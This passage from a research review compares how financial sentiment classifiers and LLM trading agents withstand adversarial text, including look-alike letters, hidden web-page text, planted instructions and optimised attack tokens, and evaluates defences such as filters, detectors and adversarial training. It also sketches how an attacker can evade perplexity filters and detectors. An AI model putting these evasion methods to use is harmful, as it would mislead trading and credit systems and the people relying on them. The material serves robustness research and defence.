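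Comparisons of existing financial models can test these predictions only roughly, because the models differ in much more than clean accuracy.

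## Clean and attacked scores compared across financial models

Only a few studies report clean and attacked scores for several models on financial text. In most of them, models with higher clean scores also score higher under attack. But this result often weakens or reverses with a different clean score, a different measure of the damage or a different attack.

### Ten models and look-alike letters

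*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* has the largest comparison. Rizvani and colleagues ran their trading system with FinBERT, two finance-tuned language models (FinGPT and FinLLaMA), Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 and six OpenAI models. The table shows each model's accuracy at matching headlines to companies, with and without look-alike letters. It also shows the share of headlines for which hidden text reversed the sentiment, and the system's 14-month return without an attack. The relative drops are calculated from the published accuracies.

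| Model | Clean matching accuracy | Accuracy under look-alike letters | Relative drop (arithmetic) | Reversed by hidden text | Clean trading return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 9% | 40% | 16.8% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 51% | 86% | 16.5% |
| 4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 62% | 45% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 47% | 43% | 15.8% |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4% | 35.7% | 62% | 81% | 16.1% |
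| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 86% | 84% | 17.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% | 87% | 86% | 15.2% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 88% | 85% | 19.5% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 99% | 66% | 19.2% |
| 4o-mini | 89.4% | 14.1% | 84% | 46% | 15.9% |

The names are the study's own. "4o-mini-high" probably means OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting, and "4o-mini" could be either GPT-4o mini or o4-mini.

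Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is exactly reversed and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then, without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For example, 4o-mini ranks tenth on clean matching accuracy and sixth under attack, so its $d^2$ is 16. The ten squares sum to 26, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 156/990, or about 0.84. The papers do not report rank correlations, so this one and the others are calculated from their published figures.

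The correlation is not just a result of how accuracy under attack is calculated. Clean accuracy varies by only 7 points, far too little to produce attacked accuracies from 0.9 to 88.4 percent. Ranking the models by relative drop also gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy under attack, so clean accuracy predicts both rankings equally well. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten models. An approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.35 to 0.97, and it would be wider if it allowed for the similarities between OpenAI's models.

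Even when the rank correlation is high, two models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely under attack. The clean accuracies of o3 and o3 Pro differ by 1.7 points, but their attacked accuracies differ by 42. If both models received all 6,012 headlines, chance could account for only a point or two of that gap. Rizvani and colleagues attribute o3's result to its reasoning, which let it recognise and correct the Cyrillic letters. This does not explain why o3 Pro, a version of the same model that spends more computation on each answer, did so much worse.

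### Why trading return reverses the answer

With trading return as the clean score instead of matching accuracy, the correlation with accuracy under look-alike letters becomes −0.35. Rizvani and colleagues base their conclusion on this comparison, noting that the most robust model was not the most profitable and that the most profitable models were among the most affected.

| Clean score | Correlation with resistance to look-alike letters | Correlation with resistance to hidden text |
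|---|---|---|
| Matching accuracy | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Trading return | −0.35 | −0.12 |

Matching accuracy measures how well a model recognises a company from its name, which is the skill that look-alike letters disrupt. Trading return also depends on the sentiment scores, price forecasts from a separate model, and how share prices moved. A model can therefore earn a high return even if it is bad at recognising altered names.

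The negative correlation comes entirely from the three finance-tuned models, which have the three highest returns but are among the four least accurate under attack. Among the other seven models, the correlation between return and attacked accuracy is 0.64, and without GPT-5 the two rankings are identical. The finance-tuned models also differ from the others in size and age. FinBERT has 110 million parameters and FinGPT 7 billion, according to *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (2026), and FinGPT is built on LLaMA2, a 2023 model. Their weakness against look-alike letters may have more to do with their size and age than with their high returns.

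Trading return is also a noisy score. The best and worst models differ by 4.3 points, while altering one company's headlines on one day changed the FinBERT system's return by an average of 4.46 points in either direction. A few different headlines could therefore have changed the models' ranking. Another reason for caution is that none of the twelve sentiment models tested in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) had a statistically significant association with the next day's share returns, although several finance-tuned models' scores correlated with earnings surprises.

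The correlation of 0.24 for hidden text uses matching accuracy, which scores a different task, so it is not a fair test of clean accuracy. The study does not give a clean sentiment accuracy for each model. The two attacks rank the models differently, with a correlation of only 0.50. FinBERT is last against look-alike letters but fifth against hidden text, while o3 Pro is third against look-alike letters and last against hidden text.

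The study's table of trading effects adds little to the evidence on look-alike letters. For nine of the ten models, the share of days on which the attack affected trading equals the drop in matching accuracy to one decimal place. Both are 44.5 for GPT-5 and 79.7 for FinLLaMA. Separate measurements of headlines and trading days would be unlikely to agree so closely.

### Three verdicts on the same trading agents

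Liu, Li and colleagues report clean and attacked scores for three AI agents, each run on three language models. The agents are FinRobot; ForcastLLM, which makes forecasts from news; and Self-Reflective LLM, which predicts share prices and explains its predictions. The only attack used was ChameleonAttack. The drops in score are calculated from the published scores.

| Agent | Language model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Relative drop in F1 |
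|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reflective LLM | Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 58% | 44% |
| FinRobot | Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 60% | 42% |
| ForcastLLM | Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 61% | 45% |
| Self-Reflective LLM | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| FinRobot | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 61% | 45% |
| ForcastLLM | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 64% | 47% |
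| Self-Reflective LLM | Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 63% | 45% |
| FinRobot | Falcon-7B | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 67% | 46% |
| ForcastLLM | Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 68% | 46% |

The same nine rows support three different verdicts:

| Score | Rank correlation with clean accuracy | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | Almost 1 | More accurate systems are much more robust |
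| Absolute drop | 0.89 | More accurate systems are less robust |
| Relative drop | −0.93 | More accurate systems are slightly more robust |

The relative drop is the fairest of the three measures. In all 18 comparisons, whether between agents that use the same language model or between language models in the same agent, the more accurate system loses a smaller share of its correct answers. The closest of these (57.8 against 58.0 percent) is within rounding error.

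But the effect is small, and it nearly disappears when performance is measured by F1. All nine systems lose 42 to 47 percent of their clean F1, even though their clean scores range from 0.54 to 0.90.

Lucky guesses could account for the rest. Suppose the task has three labels and a system picks one at random whenever it cannot classify a text. Lucky guesses would then make up about 38 percent of the correct answers from FinRobot with Falcon and 6 percent of those from FinRobot with Qwen. If the attack broke all these guesses, it must also have broken 46 percent of the Falcon version's other correct answers and 57 percent of the Qwen version's. The Qwen version, which is more accurate, would then be the easier one to fool. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that a difference of 7 points is easily reversed.

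The nine rows are also not independent tests, because most of the variation in clean accuracy comes from the choice among only three language models.

### A ranking that reverses with the attack

Liu, Li and colleagues also tested four stand-alone classifiers against six attacks. For each attack, the table gives the average of the eight published success rates, one per label in each of three datasets. AutoPrompt, GCG, Momentum and AmpleGCG are earlier methods for finding tokens that push a model toward a chosen output.

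| Attack | FinBERT | FinGPT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 7.1% | 9.1% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 17.3% | 19.3% | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| GCG | 74.8% | 76.8% | 69.8% | 59.9% |
| Momentum | 80.9% | 82.9% | 75.9% | 66.0% |
| AmpleGCG | 84.1% | 86.0% | 79.1% | 69.2% |
| ChameleonAttack | 92.3% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 85.4% |

Against TextFooler, FinBERT is the hardest to fool, followed by FinGPT, BERT and RoBERTa. ChameleonAttack reverses this order, so the rank correlation between the two is −1. Averaging does not explain the reversal, since ChameleonAttack gives the same order for all eight combinations of dataset and label, and TextFooler gives its order for seven. AutoPrompt gives the same order as TextFooler, while GCG, Momentum and AmpleGCG give the same order as ChameleonAttack except that FinGPT and FinBERT swap places.

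A fund that tested these models with TextFooler alone would pick FinBERT, the model that ChameleonAttack fools most often. The TextFooler ranking is also doubtful because the attack probably ran under very tight limits in this comparison. It changed so few labels that a fund could use the results to judge how well the models withstand casual rewording, but not a determined attacker.

The strongest attack tested is the better guide to that second question. That attack, ChameleonAttack, failed on about 15 percent of inputs to RoBERTa and 8 percent of inputs to FinBERT. Neither model would be safe to use if the attacker had its weights. A seventh attack could also change the ranking again.

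The table covers six attacks, but it can't be used to tell whether clean accuracy predicts robustness, because Liu, Li and colleagues do not report the classifiers' clean accuracies. Figures from other studies can't fill the gap because they differ too much for RoBERTa. On the full PhraseBank, *Can News Predict the Market?* reports 61 percent for RoBERTa, 89 percent for FinBERT and 92 percent for FinGPT, while *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* reports 99.9 percent for another RoBERTa, which had been fine-tuned on PhraseBank. RoBERTa is the hardest of the three models for ChameleonAttack to fool, and it could be either the least or the most accurate of them, depending on which figure is used.

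### Newer general-purpose models

Studies of OpenAI's more recent models do not rank them consistently either. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tested sentiment classification on non-financial text containing instructions meant to mislead the model. *Fake News, Real Crashes* measured how often false information changed a trading agent's behaviour. The table combines their results with the look-alike letter results, assuming that "4o-mini" there means GPT-4o mini.

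| Attack | Score | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | Accuracy (higher is better) | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Planted instructions | Accuracy (higher is better) | 49% | 88% | 89% |
| False facts | ASR (lower is better) | 43% | 93% | 100% |
| False structured signals | ASR (lower is better) | 60% | 0% | 20% |

GPT-5 is the most robust of the three against look-alike letters and false facts, but the least robust against planted instructions and false structured signals. The last row uses only 15 runs per model (five companies, three runs each), and false facts are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that calling one of these models "more robust" means little without naming the attack.

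The clean ranking of GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini also depends on the task. GPT-5 was 5 points more accurate than GPT-4o mini at matching headlines to companies. On PhraseBank, *FinSentLLM* (2025) reports slightly lower scores for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o mini, which scored 83 to 95 percent depending on how closely the annotators agreed.

Two tests of financial question answering better fit a positive relation between clean accuracy and robustness. *V-FiLLM* (2026) tested models on questions about company accounts in spreadsheets, then altered the spreadsheets in six ways. On simplified accounts, Gemma-31B scored 97.6 percent before the alterations and DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 95.6 percent. The alterations lowered their accuracy by an average of 35.7 and 47.0 points respectively, which widened Gemma-31B's lead from 2 points to 13. On full quarterly reports, the lead grew from 2 points to only about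 4.

*Expect the Unexpected* (2025) tested models on ordinary problems such as misspelt questions and badly scanned documents, and took each model's worst result on each item. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.95 to 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.92 to 0.75. Here too, the model with the slightly higher clean score lost less. However, neither test searches for the most damaging change to each input, so both measure something closer to average-case robustness than to resistance to an attacker.

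### Fraudulent text messages

Chiuseni and colleagues tested whether clean performance predicts robustness in filters for fraudulent text messages in English and Swahili. Random Forest and XGBoost are sets of decision trees that work on word frequencies. CNN+BiLSTM is an older type of neural network, and mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa are multilingual models related to BERT. The attacks disguised characters, changed the spacing and punctuation, or translated key phrases into the other language. The table shows the relative drops in F1 at the highest attack intensity.

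| Model | Clean F1 | Disguised characters | Spacing and punctuation | Translated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.957 | 23% | 35% | 5% |
| mBERT | 0.943 | 15% | 32% | 3% |
| Random Forest | 0.941 | 95% | 89% | 70% |
| CNN+BiLSTM | 0.897 | 49% | 72% | 27% |
| XGBoost | 0.895 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

mBERT and Random Forest have almost the same clean F1, but disguised characters cost mBERT 15 percent of its score and Random Forest 95 percent. On the strength of contrasts like this, Chiuseni and colleagues conclude that clean performance does not reliably predict robustness.

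Across the five models, the rank correlation between clean and attacked F1 is 0.8 for disguised characters, 0.8 for spacing and punctuation, and 0.5 for translated phrases. Random rankings of five models would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in 15, so the study is too small to show whether clean F1 predicts robustness.

Chiuseni and colleagues also stress that XLM-RoBERTa lost more than mBERT despite its higher clean score. This is true of all three attacks at high intensity, but XLM-RoBERTa lost less in five of the nine conditions, with all three attacks at low intensity and two at medium. The test set had only about 71 fraudulent messages, so a few messages could account for many of the differences.

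The old and new models faced different attacks, and using the same attacks on both would only widen the gap between them. Attacks on the two newer models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, targeted the words the model weighted most heavily, while attacks on the other three models were untargeted. In preliminary tests, untargeted attacks lowered the newer models' F1 by less than 3 percent.

The study is relevant to finance mainly because it shows how classifiers fail. Filters that depend on exact words fail when the characters change, and a program that counts words from Loughran and McDonald's lists should fail in the same way. But recognising fraud is a different task from judging what news means for an investor, and a sender of fraudulent messages may use odd spelling that would stand out in a company filing. The size of the drops is therefore not a reliable guide to how much sentiment classifiers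 would lose.

In *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite scam messages to sound more legitimate. When the prompt included ordinary scams as examples, accuracy on financial scams fell from 92 to 81 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 88 to 79 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 83 to 77 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. The models ranked in the same order under attack, but Llama, the most accurate, also had the largest relative drop, at 12 percent, compared with 10 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 percent for Claude 3 Haiku.

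This is weak evidence for either side. There were only 126 rewritten messages across all categories, so a gap of 2 points could come from one or two messages. The clean scores also come from a different, larger set of scams, so some of the drop in scores may come from the choice of messages.

### Related models and little replication

These tables contain less independent evidence than the number of models suggests. Six of the ten models in the look-alike letter test come from OpenAI. FinGPT and FinLLaMA both belong to the LLaMA family, and their scores in that test are almost the same, with attacked accuracies of 12.8 and 11.2 percent and hidden-text reversals of 84 and 85 percent. Counting them separately in a rank correlation may therefore add little information.

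Financial classifiers also share training data. For example, versions of FinBERT and FinGPT were both trained on PhraseBank, which is one of the three test sets in the comparison of four classifiers.

Replication is rare. *Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) returns to scam detection but reuses the group's earlier test set, so its results are not an independent check. FinBERT and FinGPT are the only pair of financial models that several research groups have attacked, although perhaps not in the same versions. FinGPT has the higher clean accuracy on PhraseBank and at matching companies. It was also harder to fool with look-alike letters, ChameleonAttack and the paraphrases of Turetken and Leippold. FinBERT was harder to fool with hidden text and the other five attacks in the four-classifier table. The less accurate model was therefore more robust to six of the nine attacks, but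 five of those six come from a single study.

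## What defences do to both scores

A defence that raises accuracy under attack may lower accuracy on unaltered text, which makes up most of what a financial classifier processes. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If attackers alter a share $a$ of the texts, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = (1-a)\times\text{clean accuracy} + a\times\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

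Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18 points. It raises overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than 2/(2 + 18), or 10 percent, of the texts. A fund might still use the defence if attacks are rarer than that, because an error that an attacker chose may cost more than an ordinary one.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked inputs together with their correct labels. In its full form, it solves

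$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x'\in A(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and the loss $L$ is high when the correct label gets a low probability. The inner maximum finds the most damaging permitted version of each text. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights to do better on those versions. A different version may now be the most damaging, so the search has to continue throughout training.

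Searching through synonyms for every sentence at every step would be very slow. Many programs instead shift the word embeddings $X$ inside the network by a small amount $\delta$, and replace the inner maximum with

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The program uses gradients to find the direction that raises the loss fastest, takes a few steps that way, and shrinks $\delta$ whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$. This is much quicker, but the shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to real words, so a classifier that resists them may still make errors when words are replaced with synonyms.

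A simpler version runs an attack once on the training sentences and adds the altered texts to the training set. The set might then contain "a fall in its third-quarter earnings" and "a drop in its third-quarter earnings", both labelled negative. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) points out that this training set is fixed, whereas an attacker can search again for the new classifier's mistakes.

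TRADES, a method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019, sets the balance between the two goals explicitly:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) + \beta\max_{x'\in A(x_i)} D\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the input changes, and $\beta$ sets how much this instability counts relative to the clean loss. Suppose one classifier has a clean loss of 0.20 and an instability of 0.50, and another has 0.30 and 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$ the totals are 0.25 and 0.32, so training selects the first. With $\beta = 1$ they are 0.70 and 0.50, so it selects the second. Without the clean loss, training could select a classifier that always answers "neutral", because its instability would be zero.

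### Loan descriptions

Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, tested defences on text that borrowers write for peer-to-peer lending platforms. They attacked transformers, neural networks such as BERT, and found that small changes to a loan description could substantially alter a model's output without changing the description's meaning. If the model underestimates default risk, the lender charges too little interest, and if it overestimates the risk, the borrower pays too much.

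One study compared two remedies. Adversarial training made the models more robust without reducing predictive performance. Topic modelling groups words that tend to occur together, such as "card", "balance" and "consolidate", and gives the model each text's mix of topics, for example 60 percent debt consolidation and 30 percent employment. Changing one word barely alters this mix, so the representation is more stable, and it is also easier for a loan officer to interpret. In an economic analysis, the robust models reduced mispricing and left both lenders and borrowers better off.

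The paper's abstract gives no figures for these results. It reports unchanged predictive performance only for adversarial training, and topic modelling may well reduce performance. Kriebel and Stitz (2022), in *Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text in Peer-to-Peer Lending Using Deep Learning*, report that topic models extract substantial information about credit risk from such texts, but that deep learning does better in almost all cases. *Explaining to defend* (2026) also reports a defence for peer-to-peer lending that preserves accuracy on unaltered inputs. The defence uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction.

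*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) gives detailed scores for the same kind of lending, although its attacks change numerical data rather than text. The table compares a transformer after ordinary training with one trained on FGSM, an attack that changes the inputs in a single gradient step. PGD takes several such steps, DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and S&P presumably stands for salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen values to extremes.

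| Test data | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.901 | 0.897 |
| FGSM | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| PGD | 0.872 | 0.954 |
| DeepFool | 0.878 | 0.891 |
| S&P | 0.855 | 0.852 |

Training on FGSM helped greatly against PGD, a closely related attack, but not at all against S&P. The defended model also does better on FGSM data than on unaltered data, which is suspicious because an attack should make the task harder. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its changes, so the model may have learned to infer the label from those changes.

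The effect on clean performance depends on the score. AUC fell slightly, while accuracy rose from 81.5 to 84.8 percent. But the defended model predicted fewer defaults, and the share of actual defaulters it identified fell from 77 to 68 percent. A lender could consider that a substantial drawback despite the higher accuracy.

### Three defences for FinBERT

Liu, Li and colleagues tested three defences for FinBERT on the Financial PhraseBank. The table gives the ASR on all inputs.

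| Defence | ChameleonAttack | GCG | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 75.4% | 7.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 88.0% | 60.5% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial detector | 85.0% | 55.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial training | 75.0% | 40.0% | 2.0% |

Adversarial training was the most effective defence against all three attacks, but it cut ChameleonAttack's success rate by only about a fifth, compared with almost half for GCG and 71 percent for TextFooler. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that it may not stop an attack like theirs unless the training includes that attack.

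Clean accuracy is not reported after any of the defences, so the table shows only their benefits. If the ASR counts only correct labels that become wrong, accuracy under attack is clean accuracy minus the ASR. Adversarial training would then improve accuracy under TextFooler only if it lowered clean accuracy by less than 5 points. The limits for ChameleonAttack and GCG are 17.5 and 35.4 points. If clean accuracy fell by 10 points, the defended FinBERT would therefore be more accurate than the undefended model under those two attacks, but less accurate under TextFooler and on ordinary news.

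A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

If every token in a text has a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity is 50. Gibberish usually has a much higher perplexity, but ChameleonAttack rewrites its added tokens as fluent prose, and the perplexity filter caught only 11 percent of its texts. The filter caught 34 percent of GCG's texts and 72 percent of TextFooler's, which is odd because GCG adds strings that are often meaningless, while TextFooler only swaps words.

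The separate detector, a program trained to recognise attacked text, caught 12, 46 and 81 percent respectively. (The paper's discussion gives slightly different rates.) These rates overstate the detector's usefulness. It cut TextFooler's ASR only from 7.0 to 4.5 percent, whereas catching 81 percent of the successful attacks would have cut it to 1.3 percent. If each caught text counted as blocked, the detector stopped only about 36 percent of the successful attacks and mostly caught texts that would not have fooled FinBERT.

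Filters and detectors also reject some ordinary text, and Liu, Li and colleagues do not report how much either. If 10 of 10,000 headlines are attacked, and a filter catches 1 of them but rejects 5 percent of the genuine ones, it blocks about 500 genuine headlines for each attack it stops. Financial news could cause many false alarms, because ticker symbols, unusual company names and strings of figures also get low probabilities from a general language model.

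### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning corrects suspicious characters or markup before the text reaches the classifier. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* describes a small program that converts Cyrillic look-alike letters back to Latin ones. The program stopped every look-alike attack in the test and took less than a tenth of a second per headline.

The program works so well partly because it reverses the exact substitutions that the attack used. Rizvani and colleagues note that an attacker could use other look-alikes, such as a vertical bar instead of a lowercase "l". Replacing every vertical bar with an "l" would damage genuine headlines, such as one in their data that uses a bar to separate a bank's name from a report's title.

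Hidden text causes a similar problem. A program can remove passages that a web page marks as not displayed, but an attacker can also hide text by setting its font size to zero or making it almost the same colour as the background. Reading the text from an image of the displayed page might avoid this, although Rizvani and colleagues cite evidence that such methods are not very reliable either.

They report no clean accuracy for the cleaned headlines. The Cyrillic filter probably has almost no effect on clean accuracy for English-language news, because it leaves headlines without Cyrillic letters unchanged and does not alter the classifier's weights. Broader rules would correct more attacks but also damage more genuine text. Operators might also not notice attacks that their filter missed, since a trading system can remain profitable under attack while earning less than it otherwise would.

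### Ensembles and certified defences

The ensemble defences here make many randomly altered copies of a text, classify each one, and combine the predictions by averaging or voting. SAFER replaces words with synonyms at random, and RanMASK hides words at random. Both are also certified methods, because the share of votes for a label can support a proof that small edits will not change the result.

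If RanMASK hides 90 percent of the words in each copy, any given word is visible in only 10 percent of the copies, so an attacker who changes one word can change at most 10 percent of the votes. A label that wins by 65 to 35 percent would still win by at least 55 to 45. Two changed words could make it lose by 45 to 55, so the guarantee covers only one. If RanMASK hid only 5 percent of the words, each word would appear in 95 percent of the copies, and changing one could overturn any majority.

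The guarantee therefore requires hiding most of the text, which tends to lower clean accuracy. In 2021, Li, Xu and colleagues compared eleven defences for BERT, using the common attack limits described earlier. The table shows some of their results. The "attacked" columns give accuracy under TextFooler.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
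| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Attacked texts added to training | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB (shifts embeddings) | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ (larger shifts) | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| ASCC (trains on mixtures of synonyms) | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |

On AG News, RanMASK lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18.8 points, so it would raise overall accuracy only if attackers altered more than 13 percent of the texts. For ASCC, the threshold is 19 percent on AG News and 32 percent on IMDB. FreeLB++ improved both scores, so it has no threshold. These results come from one attack and are not certified accuracies. Against BERT-Attack on AG News, RanMASK was 49.5 percent accurate and FreeLB++ was 41.8 percent accurate, slightly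 below ordinary FreeLB.

RanMASK might reduce clean accuracy more on financial sentiment than on news topics. Two or three visible words may be enough to identify a story about football, but in a 21-word sentence about earnings, the masking could easily hide the word that shows whether profit rose or fell.

Bao and colleagues provide some evidence that such defences lower clean accuracy more on short texts. They tested DISP, a defence that tries to find altered words and restore the originals, and their own method, ADFAR, on the short sentences in MR and the much longer reviews in IMDB.

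| Defence | MR, clean | MR, under TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 16.9% | 92.4% | 12.4% |
| Adversarial training | 85.6% | 34.6% | 92.2% | 34.2% |
| DISP | 82.0% | 42.2% | 91.7% | 82.0% |
| SAFER | 79.0% | 55.4% | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| ADFAR | 86.6% | 66.0% | 92.8% | 89.2% |

SAFER lowered clean accuracy by 7.2 points on MR, which has short texts, but by only 1.1 on IMDB, which has longer ones. Training set size may also matter, because the drop was only 1.8 points on SST2, which has short review texts like MR but 67,000 training examples to MR's 9,000. PhraseBank is like MR in sentence length and has similarly few examples, so a financial classifier could see the larger drop.

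ADFAR avoids most of the loss in clean accuracy because it changes only the texts that a detector flags, which leaves most ordinary text untouched. In flagged texts, it replaces some words with more common synonyms. The detector learned from attacked texts, and Bao and colleagues give TextFooler as the example of such an attack. TextFooler was also the main attack in their test, which gave ADFAR an advantage. In finance, the synonyms could also cause errors. For example, changing "the loss narrowed" to "the loss fell" would create the sentence that FinBERT mislabels.

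With BERT on IMDB, SAFER had nearly the same clean accuracy in both studies (91.3 and 91.5 percent), but its accuracy under TextFooler was 88.1 percent for Bao and colleagues and 39.5 percent for Li, Xu and colleagues. The loss in clean accuracy was therefore much easier to replicate than the gain in robustness, which depends on how researchers set up the attack.

### When a defence improves clean accuracy

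Altered training texts can be useful extra data if they show the classifier new wordings that keep the meaning of the news. For example, a financial training set may contain many positive sentences in which profit "rose" but few in which a loss "fell". Adding more sentences of the second kind, labelled positive, should help the classifier with ordinary news as well as with attacks.

Li, Xu and colleagues varied how far FreeLB++ shifts the embeddings by changing the number of steps it takes. Clean accuracy rose until 5 steps and accuracy under attack until 30, and each then declined. Between 5 and 30 steps, adding steps therefore improved accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy. The researchers suggest that very large shifts produce examples too unlike real text to be useful.

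Adversarial training can also introduce wrong labels. If an attack turns "profit rose" into "profit fell" and the program still labels the sentence positive in the training set, the classifier learns a mistake. Human readers often disagree with the labels of machine-altered texts, so it is worth checking a sample before training. Adversarial training may also teach a classifier to ignore cues that an attacker can change but that usually help on ordinary text, which is the theoretical reason the two scores conflict.

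Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) show that it matters which cues are suppressed. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, they trained a classifier to label biomedical articles by study design, such as randomised trial. The disease under study should not affect this label. In the strongest test, they replaced all the medical terms they had identified with others of the same kind, such as one cancer with another, and added random word changes.

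| Training | Clean F1 | F1 on altered text | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Medical terms masked in half the texts | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both methods | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

In domain-adversarial training, a second classifier learns to predict the article's medical topic from the network's internal representation, and training adjusts that representation to make the topic harder to predict. This involves no attacked inputs, so it is not adversarial training in the sense used here. It slightly raised clean F1 but hardly changed the ASR. Masking produced nearly all of the gain in robustness without lowering clean F1. However, when Ming and colleagues masked the terms in every training text, clean F1 fell to 0.661.

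A financial version could mask company names in some training sentences, since a name should not usually decide whether news is good or bad. But masking "rose" and "fell" would remove the information the classifier needs. Ming and colleagues' test did not search for the most damaging terms, so it mainly measured average-case robustness.

### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence can also block a particular attack without making the classifier's decisions much more reliable. Li, Xu and colleagues tested SAFER on AG News and found that accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8 percent when SAFER averaged the outputs for its altered copies of a text and 78.6 percent when it took a vote, while clean accuracy stayed at 94.3 percent. Voting tends to push the reported probabilities close to 0 or 1, so TextFooler can no longer use them to find replacements that bring it closer to success. An attack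 that does not rely on these probabilities might still find replacements that work, although the search would be harder.

A defence also has an advantage when it knows the attacker's synonyms, but a real attacker can use synonyms that the defender hasn't listed. Under TextFooler, SAFER with averaged outputs had an accuracy of 46.6 percent when it used the same synonym set as the attack and 31.8 percent when it used a different one.

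For this reason, researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and can adapt to it. If a detector $d$ returns 1 for rejected texts and 0 for accepted ones, the attacker needs a permitted version $x'$ with

$$f(x') \ne y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x') = 0.$$

The attack should therefore search for text that both fools the classifier and passes the detector, instead of checking the detector only after the classifier has been fooled. Against a perplexity filter, it can favour fluent candidates during the search. Against a random ensemble, it can average each candidate's result over several runs to reduce the effect of chance. An attack on an adversarially trained classifier should start again with the retrained weights.

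Liu, Li and colleagues do not say whether they searched for new adversarial texts to attack the adversarially trained FinBERT. If they reused texts optimised against the original model, the 75.0 percent attack success rate (ASR) comes from a transferred attack, and a new search could raise it.
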